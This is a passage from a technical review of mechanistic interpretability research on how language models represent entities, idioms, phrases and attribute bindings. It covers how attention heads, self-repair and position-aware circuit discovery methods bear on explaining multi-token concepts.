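When the researchers reversed the sign of the top neuron for Barack Obama and tripled its strength, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The top neurons for 131 of the 200 entities passed a test of this kind. The researchers also replaced names with "X" and activated the matching neuron there. On questions the model could answer with the real name, this put a correct answer in its top five 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. The Obama neuron usually responded to misspellings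 of his name, and other entities' neurons to acronyms and translations.

This is strong evidence that one neuron can give access to a model's stored information about a person, but weaker evidence about how the model combines the tokens of a name. Obama and Trump share no name tokens, so comparing them does not show whether the neuron depends on "Barack" as well as "Obama". Pairs such as Michael Jordan and Michael Jackson would be more informative. The clear results come from one model, with weaker effects in the other six, and the team chose the injection strength separately for each entity, which probably inflates the 63.3%.

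Yona and colleagues and the DeepMind team may both be right about the models they studied. A neuron that identifies Obama could also be the result of a diffuse computation in earlier layers, although the Obama neuron is in layer 2, which leaves few earlier layers for such a computation.

A third possibility is that MLPs do not store individual facts at all. In the small transformers of *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), each subject's embedding held its attributes, and the MLP selected the one needed to answer the question. The MLP still worked fairly well without retraining after the researchers replaced all the facts. However, every subject in these models had its own embedding, while "Michael Jordan" has none until the model combines the two tokens.

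### Idioms and their literal readings

A model also has to look up an idiom's meaning, but the literal reading usually remains possible. Oh et al. (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, studied 245 such idioms, mainly in the 16-layer model Llama-3.2-1B. They used unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", where the next word could be "old" or "sick" if he died, or "angry" or "mad" if he kicked a container. For each idiom, they listed 20 tokens that fit each reading and added up the probabilities the model gave to each list.

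They then replaced the output of one attention block or MLP at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the idiom sentences. In layers 0 to 3, this generally made the figurative reading less likely and the literal one more likely. The largest contrast for attention was in layer 1, where the figurative score fell by 0.30 and the literal score rose by 0.16. Replacing outputs from layer 4 onwards had little effect. The same replacement had a much smaller effect on plain paraphrases such as "He would die", except in layer 0.

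The researchers disabled heads one at a time and identified 20 "idiomatic heads", all but two of them in layers 0 to 3. To test these, they copied the outputs of the heads and early MLPs from the idiom sentence into its literal paraphrase, "He would kick the container". On average, the figurative score rose by 0.17 and the literal score fell by 0.29, while copying random components changed both by less than 0.01. The effect varied widely between idioms. Because the researchers copied the head and MLP outputs together, the test does not show which of these components recognises the idiom.

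The two readings then reach the end of the sentence by partly separate routes, with the figurative one passing mostly through the next word, "because". When the team replaced the vector at "because" in layers 4 to 10 with the corresponding vector from "He would die because", the figurative score rose by up to 0.17. The literal reading depends more on a direct route from the idiom to the final token. Replacing the idiom's vectors with those of the figurative paraphrase, while leaving "because" unchanged, lowered the literal score by up to 0.25. A researcher who reads only one position could therefore easily conclude that the model has selected one meaning.

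Context can weaken the early retrieval of an idiom's figurative meaning without preventing it. When "kick the bucket" followed a sentence about a vending machine that took someone's coins, the early layers still retrieved the figurative meaning, though less strongly. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then shifted the balance toward the literal meaning.

*Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) examined how connections between components in Gemma-2-2B process eight idioms. Gomes measured how closely the vector at the end of "That was a piece of cake" resembles the one at the end of "That was easy". By layer 4 the cosine similarity was about 0.6, compared with at most 0.45 for near-copies such as "a slice of cake". Gomes then used path patching, which changes a component's output only as input to one chosen later component. Most of the important attention between the idiom's words occurred in layers 0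 to 2, nearly always at the last word. The figurative meaning appeared in layers 3 to 5.

Four heads recurred across the idioms, and head 0 in layer 2 mattered for six of the eight. Gomes checked whether this head uses a general signal for "part of an idiom" by computing its query-key scores for matching and mismatched words:

| Query from | Key "kicked" | Key "hit" | Key "missed" | Key "faced" |
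|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bucket" | 72 | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| "sack" | 14 | 81 | 25 | 44 |
| "boat" | 18 | 6 | 70 | 8 |
| "music" | 8 | 40 | 0 | 81 |

Each word matches its own partner best, so the head has no single idiom direction. It does not seem to recognise whole idioms either. When "buckets" or "pail" replaced "bucket", the average score with "kicked" was still 66, although neither replacement forms the idiom. The head moves information about "kicked" to the noun, and other components must determine whether the pair is an idiom.

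Gomes deliberately left those other components aside and analysed only attention between words. The resulting circuit does not reproduce the model's behaviour by itself. Oh and colleagues show that early MLPs are necessary, but not how they derive the meaning "die" from "kick" and "bucket". For idioms, as for athletes, researchers have found the layers and many of the heads that gather the words, but have not yet explained the lookup.

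Probing suggests that idioms are processed at different depths. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) used probes to separate idiomatic from conventional sentences. In Llama-3.2-1B, the model that Oh and colleagues studied, the probes worked best in the middle and late layers, well after the layers where knocking out components changed the reading. In Gemma-3-1B, they worked best at the input and in early layers. The model has not yet combined the words at the input, so a probe that succeeds there must rely on the choice of words.

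### Phrases built from their parts

For phrases such as "small coffee", which need no stored entry, researchers have tried to predict the phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, did so for 823,000 phrases in four older models, including BERT and GPT-2. In most cases the best simple formula was a weighted sum of the left part *a* and the right part *b*:

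$$\hat r(ab) = \alpha_1\, r(a) + \alpha_2\, r(b) + \beta$$

The right part generally counted for more. In BERT, the weights were 12 for "green eggs" and 20 for "and ham".

Even simply adding word vectors works well in newer systems. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tested embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for search, on 8,956 English compounds such as "bookstore". For models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, the sum of the two word vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.772 to the compound's vector. A fitted linear map reached 0.868.

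High similarity can be misleading, though. Addition scored higher for BERT (0.891) than for any of the newer models, but only because BERT's vectors all point in similar directions. Unrelated compounds were often nearly as close to each other.

The formulas also have limits that no amount of fitting can remove. A sum or average is the same in either order, so it cannot tell "black hole" from "hole black", or a house dog, which is a pet, from a dog house, which is a kennel. *No Word is an Island* (2019) describes a common remedy, which is to apply a matrix to the two vectors in order. This amounts to giving each place in the phrase its own matrix, which multiplies the vector *u* of the word there:

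$$\hat w = A\,u_{\text{first}} + B\,u_{\text{second}} + c$$

"Black hole" and "hole black" can now differ, because *A* and *B* act on the same word differently. Liu and Neubig's unequal weights also allow this. But the formula still can't represent anything specific to the pair. In the earlier comparison of "black hole" with "black coffee", "small hole" and "small coffee", every term cancels, leaving zero.

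A linear formula can therefore capture word order without representing the astronomical object. Pythia's vector for a two-token name fits such a formula after layer 1, before the lookup begins.

Liu and Neubig collected human ratings of how far each phrase's meaning follows from its parts. These ratings mostly did not match how well the formula worked, although one might expect it to fail on idioms and work on ordinary phrases. Named entities did fit worse in nearly all cases, as expected. Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, found that phrase vectors depended heavily on which words the phrases contained, with little sign of composition once they controlled for shared words. So a good linear fit may show little more than that the words are still present in the phrase's vector.

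Nagar and colleagues also found that addition predicted invented compounds such as "zoodough" as well as real ones. They infer that compositionality comes from the models' architecture rather than their training data. More likely, the models learned a general pattern from training on many other compounds and applied it to new ones.

None of these phrase studies identifies heads or MLPs that build a phrase, whereas Busigin and Pinter did identify ones that reassemble split words. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on questions about adjective–noun phrases and found that the signal usually peaked in the middle layers, but a probe cannot show that those layers combined the words.

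### Which attribute belongs to which entity

A model can also connect words without forming a new concept from them. In "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", it has to keep "blue" with the cup, a pairing that holds only in this text. This is binding, which the flat list from a lens cannot show. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) credits Feng and Steinhardt with finding in 2024 that models add a shared vector, a binding ID, to an entity and its attribute. In simplified form:

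$$x_{\text{cup}} = u_{\text{cup}} + b_1, \quad x_{\text{blue}} = u_{\text{blue}} + b_1, \quad x_{\text{bowl}} = u_{\text{bowl}} + b_2, \quad x_{\text{green}} = u_{\text{green}} + b_2$$

The model retrieves the cup's colour by selecting the attribute that carries $b_1$. The leading explanation was that IDs like $b_1$ encode order, such as "first pair" and "second pair".

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether order is enough. They designed pairs of texts in which different retrieval methods would give different answers:

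| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
| Second text | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

The researchers took the vector at the last token of the second text, just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the model's run on the original text. If the vector means "second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it points directly to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie".

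Gemma-2-2B used all three methods. With 20 groups of entities in the text, it relied on order for the first and last groups, but order explained only about 20% of its answers for the middle groups. The order signal was blurred there, and the model often picked a neighbouring group. The other two methods compensated by giving a sharper signal.

The direct pointer is distinct from the answer it points to. When the second text's answer was "cod", which the original text did not contain, the patch did not make the model output "cod". The same patch one layer later did, because by then the model had retrieved the word.

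The researchers combined the three methods in a formula that scores each group *i*:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

The first term is a bell curve centered on the group that order points to, and it is wider when that group is in the middle of the list. The other terms add weight only to the group bound to the entity in the question and to the group containing the word the pointer identifies. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that used only order, and treated it as exact, scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

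This locates the information used for retrieval at the last token, in layers 16 to 18 of Gemma-2-2B, but does not identify the heads. Oh and Demberg (2026) identified the heads for a related task in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In this task, three boxes contain a rabbit, a sock and a toy. Two of the boxes swap contents, and the model has to predict what is in one of the three. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough for 89% accuracy. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of heads scored 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects.

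One group of heads determines which position the model attends to. Copying only this group's attention pattern from a run in which the answer was in a different place raised the score of the object at that place by 6.79. When the two runs had different objects but the answer was in the same place, the other run's object gained only 0.26. The swap also seems to take effect mainly when the model produces its answer, rather than when it processes the description of the swap.

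Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found where a model stores the links between entities and their attributes when each entity has several. In Llama-3-8B, most clearly around layer 15, the attributes' vectors form a rough grid, with one direction for the entity and another for the relation, such as "born in" or "lives in". Shifting the model's vectors along the grid changed its answers as predicted, while disturbing random directions had little or no effect.

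It is less clear how the pairings form. Oh and Demberg's initial search found heads that appeared to create the link between a box and its object, but none remained when the researchers reduced the circuit to its essential heads. They suggest that the link may already be in the residual stream. If so, the 38 heads would explain how the model finds the rabbit again, but not how it first linked the rabbit to its box.

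## Whether an attention head is the right unit

Many of the circuits described so far are lists of attention heads, like the 38 that find the rabbit in its box. Such a list explains a behaviour only if each head has an identifiable function that stays the same when the text changes.

Induction heads, which copy whatever followed a token the last time it appeared, come closest to this ideal. The standard test for these heads uses random tokens. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) feeds a model 128 of them, repeats the sequence, and measures how strongly each head attends from a repeated token to whatever followed that token the first time. A head that averages above 0.3 counts as an induction head. Because the tokens are random, a high score has to come from a general copying rule and not from the meaning of the text.

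### Copying tokens and copying words

Tests on random tokens don't show how a model copies a word like "waxwing", which it receives as "w", "ax" and "wing". The model could copy the tokens one at a time or copy the meaning of the whole word. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy the meaning of the whole word.

Their prompts contain a row of random tokens followed by a name or word such as "waxwing", then a line break, then the same random tokens and "w". In the corrupted version, different random tokens replace everything before the line break, so the model has nothing to copy. The researchers took each head's output at the last random token, just before the final "w", and patched it from the clean run into the corrupted one. They then measured the probability of "ax", which is two tokens ahead:

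$$\text{concept copying}(h) = \operatorname*{mean}_{c}\big[P(c_2 \mid \text{head } h \text{ patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\big]$$

Here $c_2$ is the second token of concept *c*, and the mean covers 1,024 names. A head that copies only the next token would help with "w" but not with "ax". For a matching token-copying score, the team replaced the name with random tokens and measured the probability of the first random token.

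The two scores picked out mostly different heads in all four models, and heads that scored high on one did not tend to score high on the other. The concept-copying heads were mainly in early-middle layers, while the token-copying heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. When the next word to copy was "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", the token-copying heads attended to "window" and the concept-copying heads to "ane", where the model has access to the whole word. In Llama-2-7b, a head's concept-copying score correlated moderately (0.44) with its attention to the ends of names.

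The team then disabled the top heads of each kind while Llama-2-7b worked through lists of ten words:

| Task | Token-copying heads disabled | Concept-copying heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops |

The model still copies English words under both interventions because it has two ways to copy them. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences that it was supposed to repeat word for word, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

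One experiment patched the outputs of about 80 concept-copying heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model then produced the first prompt's word, such as "child", in Chinese. Patching a different group, called function vector heads, changed the output language but not the word. So the concept-copying heads seem to carry a meaning that is independent of any particular string of tokens.

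Concept-copying heads are the best evidence that heads can handle a multi-token concept as a unit, but they support this much better for groups of heads than for single ones. The top concept-copying head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, about ten times the effect of the next head. The same head was also the model's strongest function vector head. Some other heads copied both tokens and concepts. In Pythia-6.9b, disabling the token-copying heads also damaged translation, which Feucht and colleagues tentatively attribute to the model's much shorter training.

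The experiments also leave open how the model forms a concept. Concept-copying heads read from the end of a word, after the model has combined the word's tokens, so studying them only shows how the model copies a concept it has already formed.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applied the same division to pronouns and found that disabling a small set of concept-copying heads caused large, consistent drops in accuracy. It is less clear how much models rely on concept copying in ordinary text. According to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), attention over long distances depends on exact words, so a model answering a question about "the pet" does not attend to a distant passage about "the cat". A position after a two-token match received more than twice as much attention as one after a single-token match. A model could therefore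 find an earlier "black hole" by matching both tokens, without using a representation of the concept.

### Copying names in late layers

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, studied copying without choosing heads. They gave the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B short prompts that state a name and then ask for it, such as one that introduces Einstein as a friend.

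To find which layers copy the name, they let the model read it only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. They ran the real prompt up to the start of the window and moved the vector at the name into a prompt with a placeholder. They ran that prompt through the window, then moved the vector at the final position into a fresh placeholder run, which finished the answer. The model never recovered the name with windows in the first half of its layers. It did with windows in the second half, where one group of layers around layer 20 and another near the end worked well, but the layers around 24 worked poorly. Blocking attention to the name in the two groups that worked well also did the most damage.

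Next, they stopped the words around the name from attending to it, while the final position could still read the name directly. In almost half the cases, the model gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". For the two prompts affected most, restoring this attention in only two layers reversed much of the effect, and layers 5 and 6 worked best. But when the final position could read only the surrounding words, it almost never found the name. The surrounding words apparently guide the copying without storing the name.

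These results support the distinction between copying a name's tokens and retrieving who it refers to, since the model could do the second while failing at the first. They provide little evidence about individual heads, because an eight-layer window in this model contains 256 of them. The window experiment also used only single-token names like "Einstein", so it does not show that the same layers could copy "Emily Dickinson" unaided.

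### Attention superposition

If 80 heads carry concepts, a single head may be too small a unit, or the wrong kind of unit. In attention superposition, one attention function is spread over several heads, and each head serves several functions. Where this occurs, saying "this head copies concepts" is wrong both because the head does other things and because other heads help copy concepts.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic, looked for superposition in an 18-layer model with a tool they call a multi-token transcoder. It learns to imitate one layer of the model using 100,000 features, each of which should be active only occasionally. Each feature works in three steps:

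1. An encoder measures how strongly the feature is present at each source position.
2. A weighted mix of the attention patterns of the layer's own heads moves the feature to other positions.
3. A decoder writes the feature's direction into the stream at the destination.

In symbols, leaving out some details, the transcoder's output at position *t* is

$$\hat y_t = \sum_i d_i \sum_{s \le t} \Big(\sum_h m_{i,h}\, A^{(h)}_{t,s}\Big) f_i(x_s)$$

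where $f_i(x_s)$ is the strength of feature *i* at source position *s*, $A^{(h)}_{t,s}$ is the attention of head *h* from *t* to *s*, and $d_i$ is the direction the feature writes. The weights $m_{i,h}$, called head loadings, set how much the feature relies on each head.

The team then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, this version needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens with no apparent relation. One would expect these results if the model's real functions span several heads.

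The right units might also cross layers. The team trained three sparse autoencoders on value vectors, the content that heads read at each position before attention weights it. One covered layer 4, one layer 10, and one both layers. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined to reach the same error.

Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as preliminary, and there are other possible explanations for them. A mix of attention patterns is more flexible than any single pattern, so it should fit better even if the model never combines its heads that way. Heads in layers 4 and 10 also read from the same residual stream, where information persists from layer to layer, so a shared description of both would need fewer features than separate ones, whether or not the heads work together.

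In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a different approach, called Lorsa, to train about 6,000 narrow heads to imitate the 12 original heads of each layer in the small model Pythia-160M. Each narrow head can write in only one direction, and only 64 are active at any token. About a quarter of the learned heads corresponded to functions spread over several original heads. For example, a narrow head that predicts a repeated "you" drew almost equally on heads 0 and 7 of layer 5, both induction heads. They note, however, that induction is mostly carried out by single heads, and ask why some functions have a dedicated head while others do not.

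Even narrow heads may carry only part of a concept. When Llama-3.1-8B read "36+62=", three narrow heads together moved the first number to the last position. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions, so the model can have the number available there without any single head representing 36.

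Anthropic's researchers have since used the term more carefully. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) suspect that some attention functions are spread over several heads, but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model. They are looking for a function that is hard to understand from any single head and becomes clear only when the heads are studied together. The three heads that help Llama-2-7B join word pieces are a candidate, although each may make sense alone.

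They also point out that a head can have several functions without superposition. An MLP neuron writes in one fixed direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, other neurons have to help tell them apart. A head can write in many directions, so later components can distinguish its functions from its output alone. Finding that a head has several functions is therefore not evidence that a single function is spread across several heads.

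### Redundancy and self-repair

Even if every head had a single function, it could still be hard to show which heads matter, because more than one may have the same function. For example, suppose three heads each add 0.5 to a *black hole* signal at the position of "hole", and an MLP forms the concept whenever the signal reaches 1.0.

| Heads still working | Signal | Does the concept form? |
|---|---|---|
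| Three | 1.5 | Yes |
| Two | 1.0 | Yes |
| One | 0.5 | No |
| None | 0 | No |

Disabling any one of the three heads changes nothing, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, even though disabling any two destroys the concept. Restoring heads one at a time also fails, because with all three disabled, restoring one brings the signal back only to 0.5. The researcher has to test heads together, and a model with 1,024 heads has about 524,000 pairs and 178 million triples.

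Real models have many heads with overlapping roles. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models of the same size with a dedicated copying component had only four induction heads, yet copied better. The extra heads in ordinary models may each add something, but copying evidently does not require so many.

When researchers disable a head in a real model, other components often change their contributions and partly make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. The imagined example leaves this out, because its remaining heads keep writing 0.5 whatever happens to the others. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested heads one by one on a million tokens of varied text and found self-repair for many heads in later layers, though it was usually incomplete.

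The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three "name mover" heads copy the name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) disabled all three, and the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits (the scores from which a model computes probabilities), while the contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Disabling both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of disabling each separately. Disabling the name movers while holding the backups at their normal output lowered the preference by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response matters.

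Their method for finding backups compares the effect of disabling a head before and after a known set of heads *S* is gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of disabling } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of disabling } u \text{ with } S \text{ intact}$$

In the *black hole* example, each head scores zero on the ordinary test but scores highly once another head is removed. On GPT-2 small, the method separated the eight known backup heads from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with at most 0.67 for methods that examine only the intact model. It also helped complete induction circuits in eight other models. The heads it chose beat random heads in all eight models, but beat the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

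Researchers disagree about why this compensation, also called self-repair, happens. Some of it has a simpler cause than backup heads switching on after a failure. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two heads in GPT-2 small that suppress a word the model is already about to predict. When the name movers are removed, these heads have less to suppress, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair works along these lines. Instead of only switching a component off, they varied the strength λ of its signal, where 1 is normal, 0 is neutral and −1 is fully reversed. They found that the contribution of a later component *r* follows a nearly straight line:

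$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component acts as a counterweight to the signal. For instance, with $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, it contributes −0.5 in normal operation and +0.5 once the signal is neutral. It follows the same rule in both cases, although the change makes it look like a backup that has switched on. A true backup's contribution would stay flat until the signal became weak and then jump.

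The law held for 68 of 81 components in four models that judged statements true or false. It also held for seven of the ten heads that the method could reach in GPT-2's name-copying circuit, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence against a sudden switch where the law held, but the main experiments covered only one task, which had a one-word answer.

On either account, the effect of disabling one head can greatly understate how much the model normally uses it. Most of this evidence concerns copying a name or choosing an answer rather than combining tokens. But the heads and relay positions that join word pieces also have larger effects together than separately, which suggests that similar problems arise there.

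### One head on broad data

Researchers usually identify a head's role using prompts designed for one task, which can hide the head's other roles. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten features most closely associated with each head in GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads, and the researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks. They call the 14 heads candidates for having a single role, because a head could have another role outside its top ten features.

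Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool that shows where a head attends across a broad sample of text and which features, on both sides of a connection, explain that attention. They used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, and one of their cases bears on multi-token concepts. Earlier work had identified an early-layer head that helps calculate the width of a line of text, so that the model can start a new line at the right point. On broad data, the same head also does two other jobs. It attends from "ability" to "interpret" when the tokenizer has split "interpretability", and from "776" to "1" in the year 1776.

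The head's internal vectors form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the behaviours are probably distinct functions. A researcher who tested only split words would have called this a detokenisation head, and one who tested only line breaks would have called it a line-width head. Each label would be accurate for the prompts tested. Even the label for years needs an odd exception, because the head attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones.

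A narrow task can also make a general function look specific. HeadVis showed that a head known for picking answers to multiple-choice questions attends more generally to content the model has marked as relevant, such as the right speaker in a dialogue. The team's best guess is that the head has one broad function, but they have no description of it precise enough to test.

A third head was even harder to interpret. When a sentence listed five cities as belonging to one country but one of them was foreign, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others in 98% of 185 cases. Spotting the odd one out would explain this result, but not why the head also attended, in ordinary text, from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase.

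The explanation involved an earlier head. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and this head had written Zambia-related information into the vector at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The later head was responding to what the earlier one had written at that position, which a list of the tokens it attends to would not have revealed. The same difficulty applies to any head that reads a concept from the last token of the concept's name, because the head's behaviour depends on what earlier components have written there.

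### Heads with stable roles

None of this means that every label for a head is arbitrary. Some roles recur in many models and on many kinds of text, and most of them follow simple rules:

- Previous-token heads attend one position back.
- Duplicate-token heads attend to copies of the current token.
- Induction heads find an earlier match and copy what followed it.
- Successor heads promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday".

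The evidence is strongest for the first two. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that one can predict where they attend almost entirely without knowing the wider context. Induction heads do depend on context, but they follow the same rule for any tokens. Some induction heads apply the rule more loosely. HeadVis revealed one that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because it matches sounds rather than tokens. It copies what an ordinary induction head copies, and in the same way.

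A head with one stable role can also have others. *Successor Heads* (2023) reports that one such head also completes acronyms and copies earlier words. Some of the reported stability applies only within a task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), between 77% and 87% of heads kept the same label when the researchers drew new prompts, but all the prompts came from one copying task because the researchers expected roles to differ on other tasks.

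A harder test is whether the same heads appear when a model is retrained. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small model designs from different random starting points. For each head, they searched the same layer of the other copies for the head with the most similar attention. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was close to 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. Heads in early and late layers generally had close counterparts, while those in the middle often did not. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more than others in the same layer. The residual stream varied much less across copies than the heads did.

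The largest of these models had only 124 million parameters, so the figures may not hold for modern models. If the pattern does hold, two copies of a model could represent *black hole* in similar ways but use different middle-layer heads to move that information. A claim about the residual stream's contents would then apply to both copies, while a claim about a numbered head would apply to only one.

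The attention-head roles with the best evidence concern position, repetition or order, and none is specific to a particular concept, which limits their use here. A previous-token head that copies information from "black" to "hole" would just as readily copy information from "New" to "York", so identifying that head gives only part of the route by which the model processes either phrase.

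## Circuits that ignore position, and circuits that are not unique

A circuit can show more of how information moves through a model than a list of heads can, because it also includes the connections between components. Researchers can now search for circuits automatically by scoring every connection in a model and keeping those with the largest effects. But the usual methods add up each connection's effects across all tokens, so the resulting circuit does not show at which token the model combined information. Many different circuits can also pass the same tests.

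### Scoring every connection

An edge connects a component *u*, which writes to the residual stream, to a later component *v*, which reads from it. Pythia-410m has about 80,600 edges. The direct way to score an edge is to patch what *u* sends to *v* with its value from a corrupted prompt. Patching every edge on 1,000 prompts would take more than 80 million runs.

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all these changes at once:

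$$g(u \to v) = M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{original}} \approx (z_u^{*} - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v M$$

Here *M* is a score for the model's output, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The vector $z_u$ is the output of *u* on the original prompt, and $z_u^{*}$ is its output on the corrupted one. The gradient $\nabla_v M$ measures how quickly *M* changes as the input to *v* changes in each direction. An edge therefore scores highly if the output of *u* differs between the two prompts and *M* is sensitive to that difference. Suppose the output of *u* changes by 2 in one direction and by −1 in another, and *M* rises by 0.3 and 0.1 per unit in those directions. The score is then 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

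For one prompt, EAP needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass to compute the gradients (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*). EAP loses accuracy because attribution patching is a linear approximation (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025), and a model's output rarely changes linearly. A common variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

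A typical program then builds the circuit backwards from the output. At each step, it adds the edge with the largest score, ignoring the sign, that leads into a component already in the circuit. To test the result, researchers leave the chosen edges alone and give all others their corrupted values. Wu and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$\Phi = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}}(\text{clean}) - M_{\text{circuit}}(\text{corrupted})}{M_{\text{full}}(\text{clean}) - M_{\text{full}}(\text{corrupted})}$$

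If the full model's score rises from −2 to 3 between the corrupted and clean prompts, and the circuit's score rises from −2 to 2.5, faithfulness is 0.9.

### When effects at different tokens cancel

Every component runs at every token, so an edge has a separate score at each position. The usual methods add these scores together and make a single decision about the edge. Suppose three edges have the following scores on the phrase "black hole":

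| Edge | Score at "black" | Score at "hole" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −95 | +100 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 15 |

Edge A has by far the largest effect at both tokens, but it ranks last once the program adds the scores. A circuit limited to two edges would leave it out.

Adding scores across positions can also favour an edge that has a small effect at every token. In a ten-token prompt, an edge that scores 5 at each token totals 50, so it outranks an edge that scores 40 at "hole" and 0 elsewhere. An edge that helps to combine "black" with "hole" may well follow the second pattern, because it can combine them at only one position in the prompt.

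In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured how often both errors happen in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges once by summing their signed effects over positions, and once by summing the absolute values. To measure overestimation, they compared each edge's total effect with its largest effect at any one position. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the prompts.

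| Edges compared | Changed by cancellation | Control | Changed by overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

Each error replaces about one in six of the most important edges. The rest stay the same, so a circuit that ignores position is still informative. But the names in this task are single tokens, and the errors could be larger in a task where the model has to combine tokens before answering.

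### Edges between positions

Haklay and colleagues' alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching, treats a component at each token as a separate node. The EAP formula already covers edges within one position. The method adds three more edges for each pair of positions that a head connects. For a head at "hole" that reads from "black", they are:

- the value edge, for the content that the head copies from "black"
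- the key edge, for what "black" contributes to the match that sets the attention weight
- the query edge, for what "hole" contributes to that match

To score one of these edges, the method replaces the corresponding vector with its corrupted version and recomputes the head's output at "hole" exactly. It then multiplies the change in that output by the gradient:

$$g \approx (z_{h,t}^{*} - z_{h,t})^{\top}\, \nabla_{z_{h,t}} M$$

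Only the steps after the head rely on the linear approximation. Suppose the corrupted prompt contains "small hole", and the head gives the adjective a weight of 0.9. Patching the value edge leaves that weight unchanged, so the head's output changes by $0.9\,W_{OV}(x_{\text{small}} - x_{\text{black}})$. Patching the key edge changes the weight, and any attention that "black" loses goes to other tokens.

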